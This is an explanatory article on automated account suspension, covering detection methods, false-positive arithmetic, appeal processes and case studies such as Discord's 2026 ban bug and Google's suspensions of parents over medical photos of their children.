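# Automated account suspensions, false positives and weaponized abuse reporting

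## How automated suspension works

Automated account suspension is the use of software to cut off accounts, websites and online services that appear to break an operator's rules, with little or no human judgement in each case. Social networks, email providers, companies that sell domain names and companies that run AI models all do it. The software sometimes cuts off people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who understands how it works can also try to get a chosen target suspended by filing false complaints or planting material that looks like a violation. Both problems may also affect systems that automatically stop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

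An automated suspension system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that the system treats as a violation when it is not one, and a false negative is a real violation that the system misses. A smoke alarm makes the same errors when it goes off over burnt toast or stays silent during a fire. Making the system more sensitive usually catches more real violations but also flags more innocent people. How many innocent people it flags depends heavily on how rare real violations are, and the number is higher than most people expect.

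### Why operators automate

The most obvious reason platforms automate moderation is volume. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported over eight months of 2024, or roughly 6.4 million a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would fill more than 13,000 eight-hour shifts every day, and the count excludes everything the platforms checked and left alone. The platforms report these figures themselves, and Tessa and colleagues found that old concerns about their transparency persist. But even if the total were off by a large margin, there would still be too many actions to review by hand.

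Delay also does harm. A phishing page, which imitates a bank or another trusted site, collects passwords for as long as it stays up. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, explained that the sooner Google finds new abuse images, the more likely it is that someone will identify and protect a child who is still in danger. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes an Instagram account that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew. A false negative of this kind harms an identifiable person, which helps explain why operators accept some false positives to avoid it.

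### The chain from signal to appeal

A case normally goes through five steps, whatever the operator: a signal, a decision, an action, a notice and an appeal. Google's handling of child sexual abuse material, as Jasper describes it, is a fairly complete example. Software flags a file in a user's account, and specialist reviewers confirm what it is. Google then removes the file, reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and often suspends the account. The owner can appeal to Google's child safety team, which can reinstate the account. In the first half of 2022, Google made over one million of these reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts.

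The signal that triggers an automated suspension can come from the operator's own scanning or from a complaint. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists both for the company's AI model Claude, as proactive detection and user reporting. Scanning covers several different techniques, and they do not all prove the same thing.

Hash matching software computes a hash, a short digital signature, from an image or video and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already confirmed as illegal. About 90% of the imagery that Google reported in 2022 matched known material. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports (about 84%) that the company sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026. A match is strong evidence that a file is identical or nearly identical to a listed one, but it doesn't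 show who put the file there or whether the account's owner knew about it. A wrong entry in the list will produce a wrong match every time that file turns up. Google has people check each hash before adding it.

A list of known images can't identify new ones, so operators use a classifier, a model trained on confirmed examples, to score how closely a new item resembles them. The operator sets the score at which the system flags an item. Classifiers accounted for 2,018 of Anthropic's reports in the same half-year. The score doesn't take into account who took the picture, for whom, or why. Google has a specialist confirm each new image before reporting it, which should catch plain misreadings, but a reviewer who sees only the image doesn't know those circumstances either. Jasper calls Google's false-positive rate "incredibly low" but gives no number.

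Automated systems can flag an account for **unusual behaviour**, which includes both what the account does and who it is connected to. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), liking or saving violating content can count against a user, and so can membership in a group that Meta removed for severe violations. Checking behaviour can expose a spam network whose individual messages all look harmless, but it can't reliably distinguish an account's owner from a thief who is using it. Some people who sent public comments to the Oversight Board complained that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers broke into them.

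An abuse report from a user, a company or another machine can draw attention to things that scanning misses, such as a threat that makes sense only to its target. On its own, a report proves only that somebody complained. Better reports include evidence that the recipient can check. For a phishing page, the *Advisory* on domain abuse from ICANN, the organisation that contracts with the companies running most of the internet's domain names, lists a screenshot, the name of the institution being imitated and the full web address as an example. ICANN also forbids domain sellers to put their report forms behind a login, which keeps reporting open to any victim but also to anyone with a grudge.

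Meta told the Oversight Board that when a whole account is reported, it looks at the profile picture, the name, the record of past violations and a limited number of recent posts. Basing the decision on a sample is probably unavoidable at this scale, but it means that whatever the sample happens to include strongly affects the outcome.

### Two routes to losing an account

For most violations, the operator removes the post and adds a strike to the user's record rather than suspending the account immediately. Penalties grow as strikes accumulate. Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) lists the penalties for Facebook. One strike brings a warning, and two to six bring limits on particular features. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and ten or more for 30 days at a time. If the violations continue, Meta disables the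 account. Strikes expire after a year. It is less clear exactly when Meta will disable an account, and the Oversight Board found that Meta's explanations contradicted each other on when the 30-day penalty begins.

YouTube's penalties escalate in fewer steps. After an initial warning, the first strike blocks uploads for one week and the second blocks them for two, according to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*. A third strike within 90 days terminates the channel.

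The other route to suspension is a single violation that the operator judges severe enough. Meta disables accounts this way for posting child sexual exploitation content, for threats that pose a real risk of physical harm, and for some dealing in high-risk drugs. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* lists predatory behaviour, pornography and spam as examples of severe abuse, so the category includes much more than the most serious crimes. YouTube also terminates channels that exist mainly to break a rule, such as by impersonating someone.

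The routes differ most in how much a mistake harms the user. A false positive on the strike ladder usually leads to a warning or a few days without being able to post, and the user has time to contest it. Meta cancels the strike if it finds it made a mistake. Under the severe-violation rule, the user loses the whole account at once and may first learn of it from a failed login. But if the accusation is true, waiting for a second opinion can also do the most harm in these cases.

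### What the action cuts off, and who can take it

Operators use their words loosely. Meta "disables" accounts, Anthropic "bans" them, and a domain seller places a "hold". It is more useful to sort the actions by their reach and by whether the operator means them to last:

- Removal takes down one item, such as a post or a file, and leaves the account working.
- Suspension cuts off an account, a domain or a service in a way that the operator can reverse.
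- Termination cuts it off with the intention that the decision is final, often with deletion of data. A successful appeal may still undo it.
- A halt stops a running AI agent, or withdraws the credentials, tools or listing that the agent needs to work.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes some of the same distinctions. It lists the removal of specific items separately from the suspension or termination of a service or an account.

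A website or an agent depends on several companies at once, and each of them can switch off something different.

| Who acts | What they can cut off | What can stop along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as a social network | A post, a feature or an account | Contacts, messages and income that depend on the account |
| Host, which keeps a website's files on its servers | A page, a site or a customer's whole service | Other sites and data under the same contract |
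| Domain registrar, which sells and manages domain names | A domain | The website, its email and every subdomain |
| Domain registry, which runs an ending such as .com | A domain, over the registrar's head | The same |
| AI provider | A user's or an organisation's access to a model | Any product or agent that runs on that access |
| Agent registry, a directory in which other services look up agents | An agent's listing | Work with services that accept only listed agents |

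Domain suspensions show how an action taken at the wrong level can affect more than its target. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains that a registrar can set a code named clientHold and a registry can set one named serverHold. Under either code the domain no longer resolves, so browsers can't find it. Neither company can block a single page or subdomain this way. To stop city.example.com, they must switch off example.com and everything under it.

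ICANN's *Advisory* describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, the registrar places a hold within two business days on a five-day-old domain whose only content is a fake bank login. In the second, a phishing page appears on a car dealership chain's three-year-old domain, apparently because someone broke into one franchisee's section. The registrar leaves that domain running and tells the owner to delete the page by a set date, because a hold would cut off the company's email and all the other franchisees. Both abuse reports were accurate, but the right response depended on facts they did not contain.

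AI providers now cut off accounts on a scale that recalls social networks. By its own count, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The jump is hard to interpret because the total does not separate misuse of the model from other grounds for a ban, such as opening an account in an unsupported country. A business customer can also have more at stake than a single user. Anthropic ties its warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across a customer's entire API account, the connection through which other software uses the model, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If a firm serves thousands of people through one such account, their violations presumably all count together. Anthropic can also pause a whole organisation for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing.

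### Notice and appeal

EU law requires companies that store users' content, including web hosts, to give a user a statement of reasons whenever they restrict that content or the user's account. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement covers the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, and the facts of the case. Practice varies more elsewhere. YouTube sends an email or shows a message at login. The Oversight Board accepted more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had received no explanation they could understand.

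Suspended users can appeal by asking the operator to review the decision. YouTube gives them a year to do so and limits the number of attempts. In the meantime, the owner of a terminated channel cannot download its videos, whereas Anthropic lets banned users export at least some of their data. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means, but how much human involvement this requires is debatable. According to a 2024 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the wording leaves room for staff to supervise the process without examining each complaint.

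Many appeals succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. These percentages are not error rates for all decisions, because the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic received only three or four appeals for every hundred bans. Spammers with many accounts may open new ones instead of appealing, and innocent users may give up or never find the form.

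## Why accurate detectors still suspend innocent people

A detector can judge almost every item correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if real violations are rarer than its mistakes. Effective human review can catch many of those mistakes before anyone loses an account.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

The base rate is the share of items a detector checks that are real violations, and the detection rate is the share of those violations that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. When innocent items vastly outnumber violations, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is low.

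Suppose a platform checks 10 million items a day and one in 100,000 breaks the rules, which makes 100 violations. Its detector catches 95% of violations and flags only 0.01% of innocent items. Each day it flags 95 violations and about 1,000 innocent items, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 9%.

The same calculation works for any detector. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of everything it checks, the system correctly flags a share b × d and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

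precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A detector can't correctly flag more violations than exist, so its false positive rate has to be well below the base rate of violations before most flags are correct. For 90% of flags to be correct in the example, the platform would have to cut its false positive rate from one in 10,000 to about one in a million.

A high accuracy figure can hide this problem. If accuracy means the share of items judged correctly, the detector in the example is 99.99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would score even higher, at 99.999%, because it would be wrong about only the 100 violations.

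Real base rates can be lower still. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews a temporary EU law that let email and messaging providers scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. Microsoft told the Commission that it had processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. At that base rate, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 2.5%. Microsoft itself should make far fewer false matches than that detector because it matches files against known material.

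The same report contains an example of how easily the rates get mixed up. It says a classifier made by Thorn, a US non-profit, can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if roughly one item in ten is a violation, which might be the case in a test set but not in ordinary uploads. If one upload in 100,000 is a violation, a 0.1% false positive rate on 10 million uploads a day would produce about 10,000 false flags and at most 100 correct ones, so precision would be below 1%.

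Suppose a person reviews each of the 1,095 flagged items, out of 10 million, before the platform suspends anyone. If this reviewer dismisses 95% of the false flags and upholds 98% of the true ones, about 50 false flags and 93 true ones remain, and precision rises to about 65%. If every flag belongs to a different account, the platform still suspends about 50 innocent people a day, or 18,000 a year.

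If the platform then removes the reviewer, precision falls back to 9%. Each day, the platform catches two more violations and suspends 950 more innocent people with the same detector. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise an innocent item, which isn't always possible from the image alone.

### When it makes sense to act on a doubtful flag

A 9% chance of guilt sounds far too low to justify a suspension, but that depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_f be the cost of a wrongful suspension and C_m the cost of a missed violation, and let p be the probability that a flagged case is a real violation. Suspending the account carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, because the user may be innocent. Leaving it alone carries an expected cost of p × C_m. Suspension is the cheaper choice when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

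p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If acting against an innocent user is as bad as missing a violation, the operator should act only when a violation is more likely than not. If missing a violation is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to a 10% probability, and at 99 times as bad it drops to 1%. A low threshold can therefore be reasonable when the harm is severe, such as when the account may belong to someone who is abusing a child. It's much harder to justify for spam, since a missed message usually wastes a few seconds of each reader's time.

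The rule applies to each case separately. A precision of 9% is an average, and the weakest flags will be less likely than that to be correct. An operator can also pause uploads temporarily instead of banning the account, which harms an innocent user far less and limits the damage while someone checks. Because C_f is lower for a pause, the threshold for a pause is lower too. According to the European Commission, providers can set their tools to miss as little as possible and rely on human review to filter out the extra false positives. This is a sensible use of a low threshold as long as the provider holds off the penalty until the review is done.

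However, operators don't bear most of C_f, the harm from a wrongful suspension. The user may lose contacts, income and reputation, whereas the company loses one user, who often paid nothing. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the threshold for suspending an account should be a 10% probability of violation. A company that counts all the harm from missed violations but only a tenth of the harm from wrongful suspensions would set it at about 1%.

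Operators don't bear all of C_m either. When a phishing page steals someone's savings, the victim loses the money and the web host usually doesn't. If an operator bears a tenth of both costs, its threshold stays where it should be. The objection holds only if operators bear a larger share of one cost than the other. There is some reason to think they do, since a missed threat can bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press, while a wrongful suspension usually leads only to another appeal.

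*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, describes a case that fits this pattern. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. This suggests that the harm to her had little effect on Meta before then, though a single case can't show where the company sets its thresholds.

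The objection is most serious for human review. In the worked example, the operator pays for 1,095 checks a day, and most of the benefit goes to 950 people who will never know they were at risk. A company that ignored C_f would have no reason to pay for those checks. The EU's law on voluntary scanning countered the incentive to skip them by requiring human oversight and a complaints procedure.

### Four kinds of error

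The arithmetic treats every wrongful suspension alike, but they have different causes:

- In a wrong classification, the detector mistakes an innocent item for a violation.
- With missed context, the detector correctly recognises what an item shows, but the circumstances make it innocent. A photo of a sick child that a parent takes for a doctor is the usual example.
- In a broken process, the operator's procedure imposes a penalty that the evidence, or its own reviewer, does not support.
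- In wrong linking, the violation is real but the system attributes it to the wrong person or account. Meta's deletion of Rodney's accounts was probably an error of this kind, if the hackers posted the material.

A better detector mainly reduces wrong classifications. It may make missed context harder to correct, because a reviewer who knows the software is nearly always right about what an image shows has less reason to ask why someone took it. Correcting wrong linking requires evidence about who controlled the account at the time.

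A process can fail even when the judgement it requires is easy. Meister (2026) reported in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that in June 2026 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. One was apparently a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the mistake only after Meister asked about it. A host that trusted the notice could have cut off a customer, even though watching the videos would have exposed the error.

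### The Discord bans of 2026

Around the start of July 2026, users of the chat service Discord began to complain that it had banned them for posting harmless pictures. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) lists chessboards, screenshots of spreadsheets and inventory screens from the video game Minecraft among the images users blamed. On 7 July, Washenko's *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (2026) reported about 8,200 wrongful bans.

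GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) gives the fullest account of Discord's explanation. The system compares uploads with known harmful material and flags anything similar enough. Discord knows that this produces false positives, so a member of its safety team reviews each flag. During the review, the system should only pause the user's uploads. A bug made it ban the account instead and also stopped it from lifting the ban after staff had cleared the user.

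LevelUp describes this as a fault that skipped human review, but according to Discord, reviewers examined the cases and found these users innocent. The bans took effect before the reviewers decided and stayed in place afterward. For the users, the effect was much the same as removing the reviewer in the worked example, because every false match could now get someone banned.

The similarity matching presumably produced false matches before May as well. While the process worked, an innocent user would have noticed at most a short interruption to uploads. The bug turned these false matches into bans. It went unnoticed for weeks, although Discord's staff were clearing the accounts throughout. Apparently nobody was comparing the cleared accounts with the banned ones, which would have exposed the problem quickly.

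Discord's counts of wrongly banned accounts differ slightly. Its support team counted about 8,200 from May until the week before the announcement, plus 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave about 8,000 before the weekend and about 200 during it. By either count, the bug banned more than a hundred innocent users a day on average. Vishnevskiy attributed only the 200 weekend bans to grid-like images. The other 8,000 or so involved "other benign images", so the chessboards that dominated the coverage account for a small share of the bans.

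Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) points out that the 8,000 wrongly banned users are a very small share of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. But most of those monthly users never came close to being banned. Judging how reliable Discord's bans were would require the number of correct bans the same system issued in those months, which Discord's statement did not include.

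Discord says it has restored every affected account. Windows Central reports that readers on X attached a correction disputing this, and LevelUp found commenters who were still locked out. Some of them may have lost their accounts for other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether Discord missed anyone.

### What the official figures count

The European Commission has published Google's error rate, which Jasper left out, along with figures from four other providers. The providers calculated these figures differently, so they are not directly comparable.

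| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Automatically flagged items, found by hash matching, that reviewers did not confirm |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as new abuse material or grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items that Meta restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on |
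| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Restrictions it reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | Too little data for a rate, though it reversed decisions on 34 items |

Google and Yubo measured what share of their software's flags were false before a person stepped in. Subtracting that share from 100% gives precision. Google's precision was above 99% in 2024 and Yubo's was 87%. Most of the gap is probably because Google's figure covers matches with known files, while Yubo's software has to judge new images and recognise grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust for sexual purposes.

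Meta's 0.32% is closer to a minimum than to an error rate, because it includes only the mistakes that a user contested and Meta then conceded. In 2023 users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million items, or 7%, and Meta restored fewer than 5% of those. Any wrongful removals among the other 93% aren't counted.

Yubo's error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. In 2023 the company suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU over child safety and restored about 50 after appeals. Meta's method would give an error rate of about 0.6%, while Yubo reported 20% for its software. Most of the false flags behind the 20% presumably never led to a suspension, because moderators dismissed them.

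Google's appeals suggest that better matching won't remove every error. Google reinstated 10 accounts from 297 appeals in 2023 and 19 from 216 in 2024, even though the share of unconfirmed matches halved. If unconfirmed matches never lead to suspensions, a reviewer must have agreed with the software before each of these users was suspended. Missed context or wrong linking could explain those suspensions. But the numbers are tiny, and the Commission complains that providers did not explain why they reinstated accounts.

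Testimony to the US Congress in 2019 put the false positive rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching software, at no more than one in 50 billion. At that rate, the 21.3 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023 and 2024 should have produced less than one false match, yet Microsoft reversed decisions on 34 items. The two figures could both be correct, because the PhotoDNA estimate presumably covers only cases in which the software confuses two different images. It would not include errors caused by a wrong entry in the list of known material or a bad decision by a reviewer.

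Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against this scanning, is much more critical of the report. His *Chat control evaluation report* calls it an admission of total failure in data collection and objects to what he considers significant error rates. He is right that the data are poor. The Commission concedes that it can't tell from them whether the scanning is proportionate, though it found no sign that it isn't. "Significant" describes Yubo's error rates better than Google's.

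The 30% reversal rate for appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act covers disputes about every kind of rule, so it is weak evidence about any single detector. In appeals over child abuse material, Meta reversed only 2% to 5% of its decisions.

Police statistics measure a later stage, after NCMEC has passed the company reports that concern Germany to the BKA, the country's federal criminal police. Germany's interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse counted 205,728 such reports in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, again about half of the total, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament.

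The share of irrelevant reports seems to have grown since. BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* (2026) gives more than 100,000 relevant reports for 2025 but no total. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* reports that, according to the BKA, most reports that year were criminally irrelevant. It also attributes to Breyer a figure of 113,000 private photos, videos and chats that reached the German authorities without justification. Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month in June, although the EU law on voluntary scanning had lapsed in April 2026.

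Breyer calls the irrelevant reports false alarms, which they are for the police, but not all of them are detector errors. A company may correctly identify an image that breaks its own rules or that US law requires it to report, even if the image isn't criminal under German law. Swedish authorities told the Commission that some of the reports they receive don't describe crimes under Swedish law either. The German figure also counts reports rather than people, and one user can be the subject of several. It includes wrong classifications, missed context and differences between legal systems, in unknown proportions.

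Even the relevant reports lead to a smaller number of cases. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that out of the 205,000 reports, his office forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. The remaining users weren't necessarily innocent, since several reports may belong to one case and the police can't always identify a suspect.

### The wrongful bans at Meta

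Users have complained about wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram since 2025, and the complaints intensified in 2026. In March, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. Within months it laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done that work. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

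Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, and their accounts had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review.

Cases like hers show that Meta makes serious mistakes and that its appeals don't always correct them, but they can't show how often this happens. The New York Times asked Meta about five accounts, and journalists tend to choose cases that look unjust. The petition is also a poor measure, since people can sign it without having lost an account, and some of those who did lose one may have broken the rules.

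Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts. But the 13% figure doesn't show how many people the new tools wrongly ban, because that depends on how many mistakes the staff made. If human reviewers would have wrongly banned 100,000 people, the new tools would still wrongly ban 87,000. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" includes missed violations. If it does, the total could fall while the number of wrongful bans rose. Meta could estimate how often it wrongly disables accounts by having outside reviewers check a random sample of disabled accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and it could publish the result.

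## The Google medical photo cases and the scope of a suspension

In February 2021, Google disabled the accounts of two American fathers, within days of each other, over photos each had taken of his sick child for a doctor. In both cases, a human reviewer agreed with the software, and the father lost his whole account over a few images. Google refused to restore the accounts even after the police had cleared the men. Kashmir Hill reported the cases in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022), and they are the reason such photos are the usual example of missed context.

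### From the photo to the refused appeal

Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco who gave only his first name, noticed one Friday night that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. He took photos with his Android phone to track the problem. A nurse booked a video consultation for the next morning and asked for pictures in advance, so Mark's wife texted some from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up.

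Mark's phone also backed up his photos to Google's servers automatically. A classifier flagged them, and according to The New York Times, a human moderator would then have checked that they met the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "a severe violation" of its policies. It also reported him to NCMEC and searched the rest of his account, where it found a video that it also considered a problem.

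Mark had once worked as an engineer on another company's tool for taking down videos, and he assumed that a person would soon notice the mistake. He filled out a form asking for a review and explained his son's infection. A few days later, Google refused without giving a reason.

Mark did not know that the San Francisco police were already investigating him. Within a week of the photos, they had served search warrants on Google and his internet provider for his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but the suspension had cut off Mark's phone number and email address, and Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. When Mark asked him to tell Google he was innocent, the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed again and attached the police report,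 but Google still refused and later told him it was deleting the account permanently. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

The other father, Cassio, lives in Houston. He photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request, and his phone backed up the pictures in the same way. He also sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. A detective called him in that autumn and cleared him quickly after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google didn't restore his account either, although he was a paying customer.

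### Why a low error rate did not protect them

The software and the reviewers were right about what the pictures showed. Hill saw Mark's photos and called the decision to flag them understandable, since they were explicit images of a child's genitals. They were innocent because of who took them and why, which nobody could establish from the images alone. Google had trained its classifier on harmless pictures as well as illegal ones so that it wouldn't flag a baby in a bath. Such training can help when the harmless context is visible in the photo, as a bath is, but a doctor's request isn't visible.

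Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted paediatricians to prepare its reviewers for conditions that might appear in medical images. She also said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. However, he had noticed swelling, which is presumably harder to recognise for someone who has never seen the child. The messages with the doctor would have been much better evidence, as they were for the detective in Houston.

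The low error rates that Google cites don't cover this kind of case. Jasper attributed Google's "incredibly low" rate to comparisons with confirmed material, and the 0.54% that the European Commission published for 2024 covers only hash matching. A father's new photo has no earlier copy to match. Even for known files, the 0.54% excludes any mistake that both the software and the reviewer make.

New images made up about 10% of what Google reported in 2022. If they also accounted for a tenth of the roughly 270,000 accounts it suspended in the first half of that year, that would be about 27,000 suspensions. If reviewers misjudged the context in 1% of those cases, Google would have wrongly suspended about 270 people in six months. The real number could be much higher or lower, since Google has not published an error rate for new images.

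Appeals give a rough idea of how much the rate of wrongful suspensions can differ from the matching error rate. In 2024, Google reported 503 accounts for sending abuse material through services covered by the EU's law on voluntary scanning, and it reinstated 19 accounts after appeals. If all 19 were among the 503, Google reversed its decision on nearly 4% of them, about seven times its matching error rate. Some of the appeals may have concerned accounts that Google had suspended earlier.

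A context error can also spread to other companies. NCMEC adds hashes of new abuse images to a list that it shares with the industry. If its staff added the hash of an innocent medical photo by mistake, other companies' software could correctly match the file and flag anyone who had a copy. Google's check of each hash might not catch the mistake, because a second reviewer of the same picture would know no more about the doctor than the first. Mark's wife deleted the photos from her iPhone when she learned about the list, though nothing in the reporting suggests that NCMEC had added them.

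### Google's defence

Google stood by both decisions after the police cleared the men. In Mark's case, it also cited a video he had made six months earlier, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it but thought it was probably a private family moment with his wife and son. The police had access to everything in the account and found no crime. Their conclusion is strong evidence that he wasn't the kind of user the severe penalty is meant for, though it doesn't prove that he followed Google's policies, which can be stricter than criminal law.

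Google's best argument is that scanning for new images can find children whom nobody else is looking for. Its *What is CSAM?* describes a user whose account contained previously unidentified abuse images from a classroom, apparently produced by the user. Google reported the user, which led to two children being identified and protected. In another case, a single known file led the police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and three children were rescued. Google selected these examples, but they show why a company might take one image very seriously.

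Google's figures don't show how often a suspension helps. In 2021, Google filed over 600,000 reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, and by the middle of 2022 it had already disabled more accounts than in all of 2021. Brooks (2026) reports in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. That figure shows how much Google depends on the software, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports were correct. Even counts of victims can include errors. NCMEC said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, and The New York Times found that this total included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

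Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, gave another reason for caution in a later Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently, so even an innocent picture can do harm in some settings. This is a better reason to stop such an image from circulating than to punish the parent who took it. The same article cites a small Facebook study in which more than 75% of users flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children showed no malicious intent.

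### What changed after the reports

In October 2022, two months after Hill's article, Jasper said Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let users support an appeal with documents from independent professionals or the police. Mark had already sent a police report, so the change would have helped him only if reviewers gave such a document more weight.

*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes Hill's December follow-up about a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old son had used her old phone to upload a YouTube video of himself dancing naked. Google rejected the mother's appeal in August. It reinstated her account four months after she lost it, and only after the Times asked about it, but didn't tell her it was working again.

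In a similar case under the new process, Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, lost her account in September 2023 after one of her seven-year-old twins filmed his bottom on a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. This time Google told her that the reason was child exploitation, so she could explain in her appeal that her sons had posted the video. Google rejected the appeal and her later attempts. Support staff told her that the video broke the rules even if a child had posted it innocently. According to the NZ Herald, Google acknowledged that the upload wasn't malicious and restored the account a day after a Times reporter asked about it.

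Missed context also affects cases that don't involve family photos. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google correctly identified the images as abuse material and suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to child protection organisations, which led to its removal from the site that hosted it. He remained locked out for months, until 404 Media contacted Google and the company reviewed his account again.

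Three of these users got their accounts back after a journalist intervened. People mostly contact journalists when their appeals have failed, so the cases can't show how often Google's appeals work. But the cases do suggest that some reviewers reject explanations that the company accepts after a closer look. According to an update from Hill in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, the two fathers never recovered their accounts, though one retrieved some of his data from the police.

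### The gravity of an accusation and the breadth of a penalty

The scope of a suspension is everything that stops working because of one decision, including things unrelated to the alleged violation. The three parents whose losses the Times described in detail were cut off from much more than the service that held the image.

| User | What Google objected to | What the user lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Medical photos in a backup, and a family video | More than a decade of email, contacts and photos, his phone number, and access to other accounts that sent security codes to that number or his email |
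| Cassio | Medical photos in a backup and in chat messages | A decade-old account, including the email address he was using to buy a house |
| Watkins | A video on YouTube, which she didn't use herself | Email, photos, documents, messages about her work schedule, bank statements, and an app that she opened with her Google login |

Part of the damage from a suspension comes from using one account for many services. Google's *Your account is disabled* explains that a user can no longer sign in to Google's services or use "Sign in with Google" on other companies' sites. Mark's accounts with other companies still existed, but he couldn't receive the codes he needed to get into them. When Cassio asked to change his email address, his mortgage broker became suspicious, and his estate agent had to vouch for him.

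A serious accusation can justify acting quickly and on weaker evidence, but it does not by itself justify a broad penalty. How much the user loses should depend on which services they could use to cause harm.

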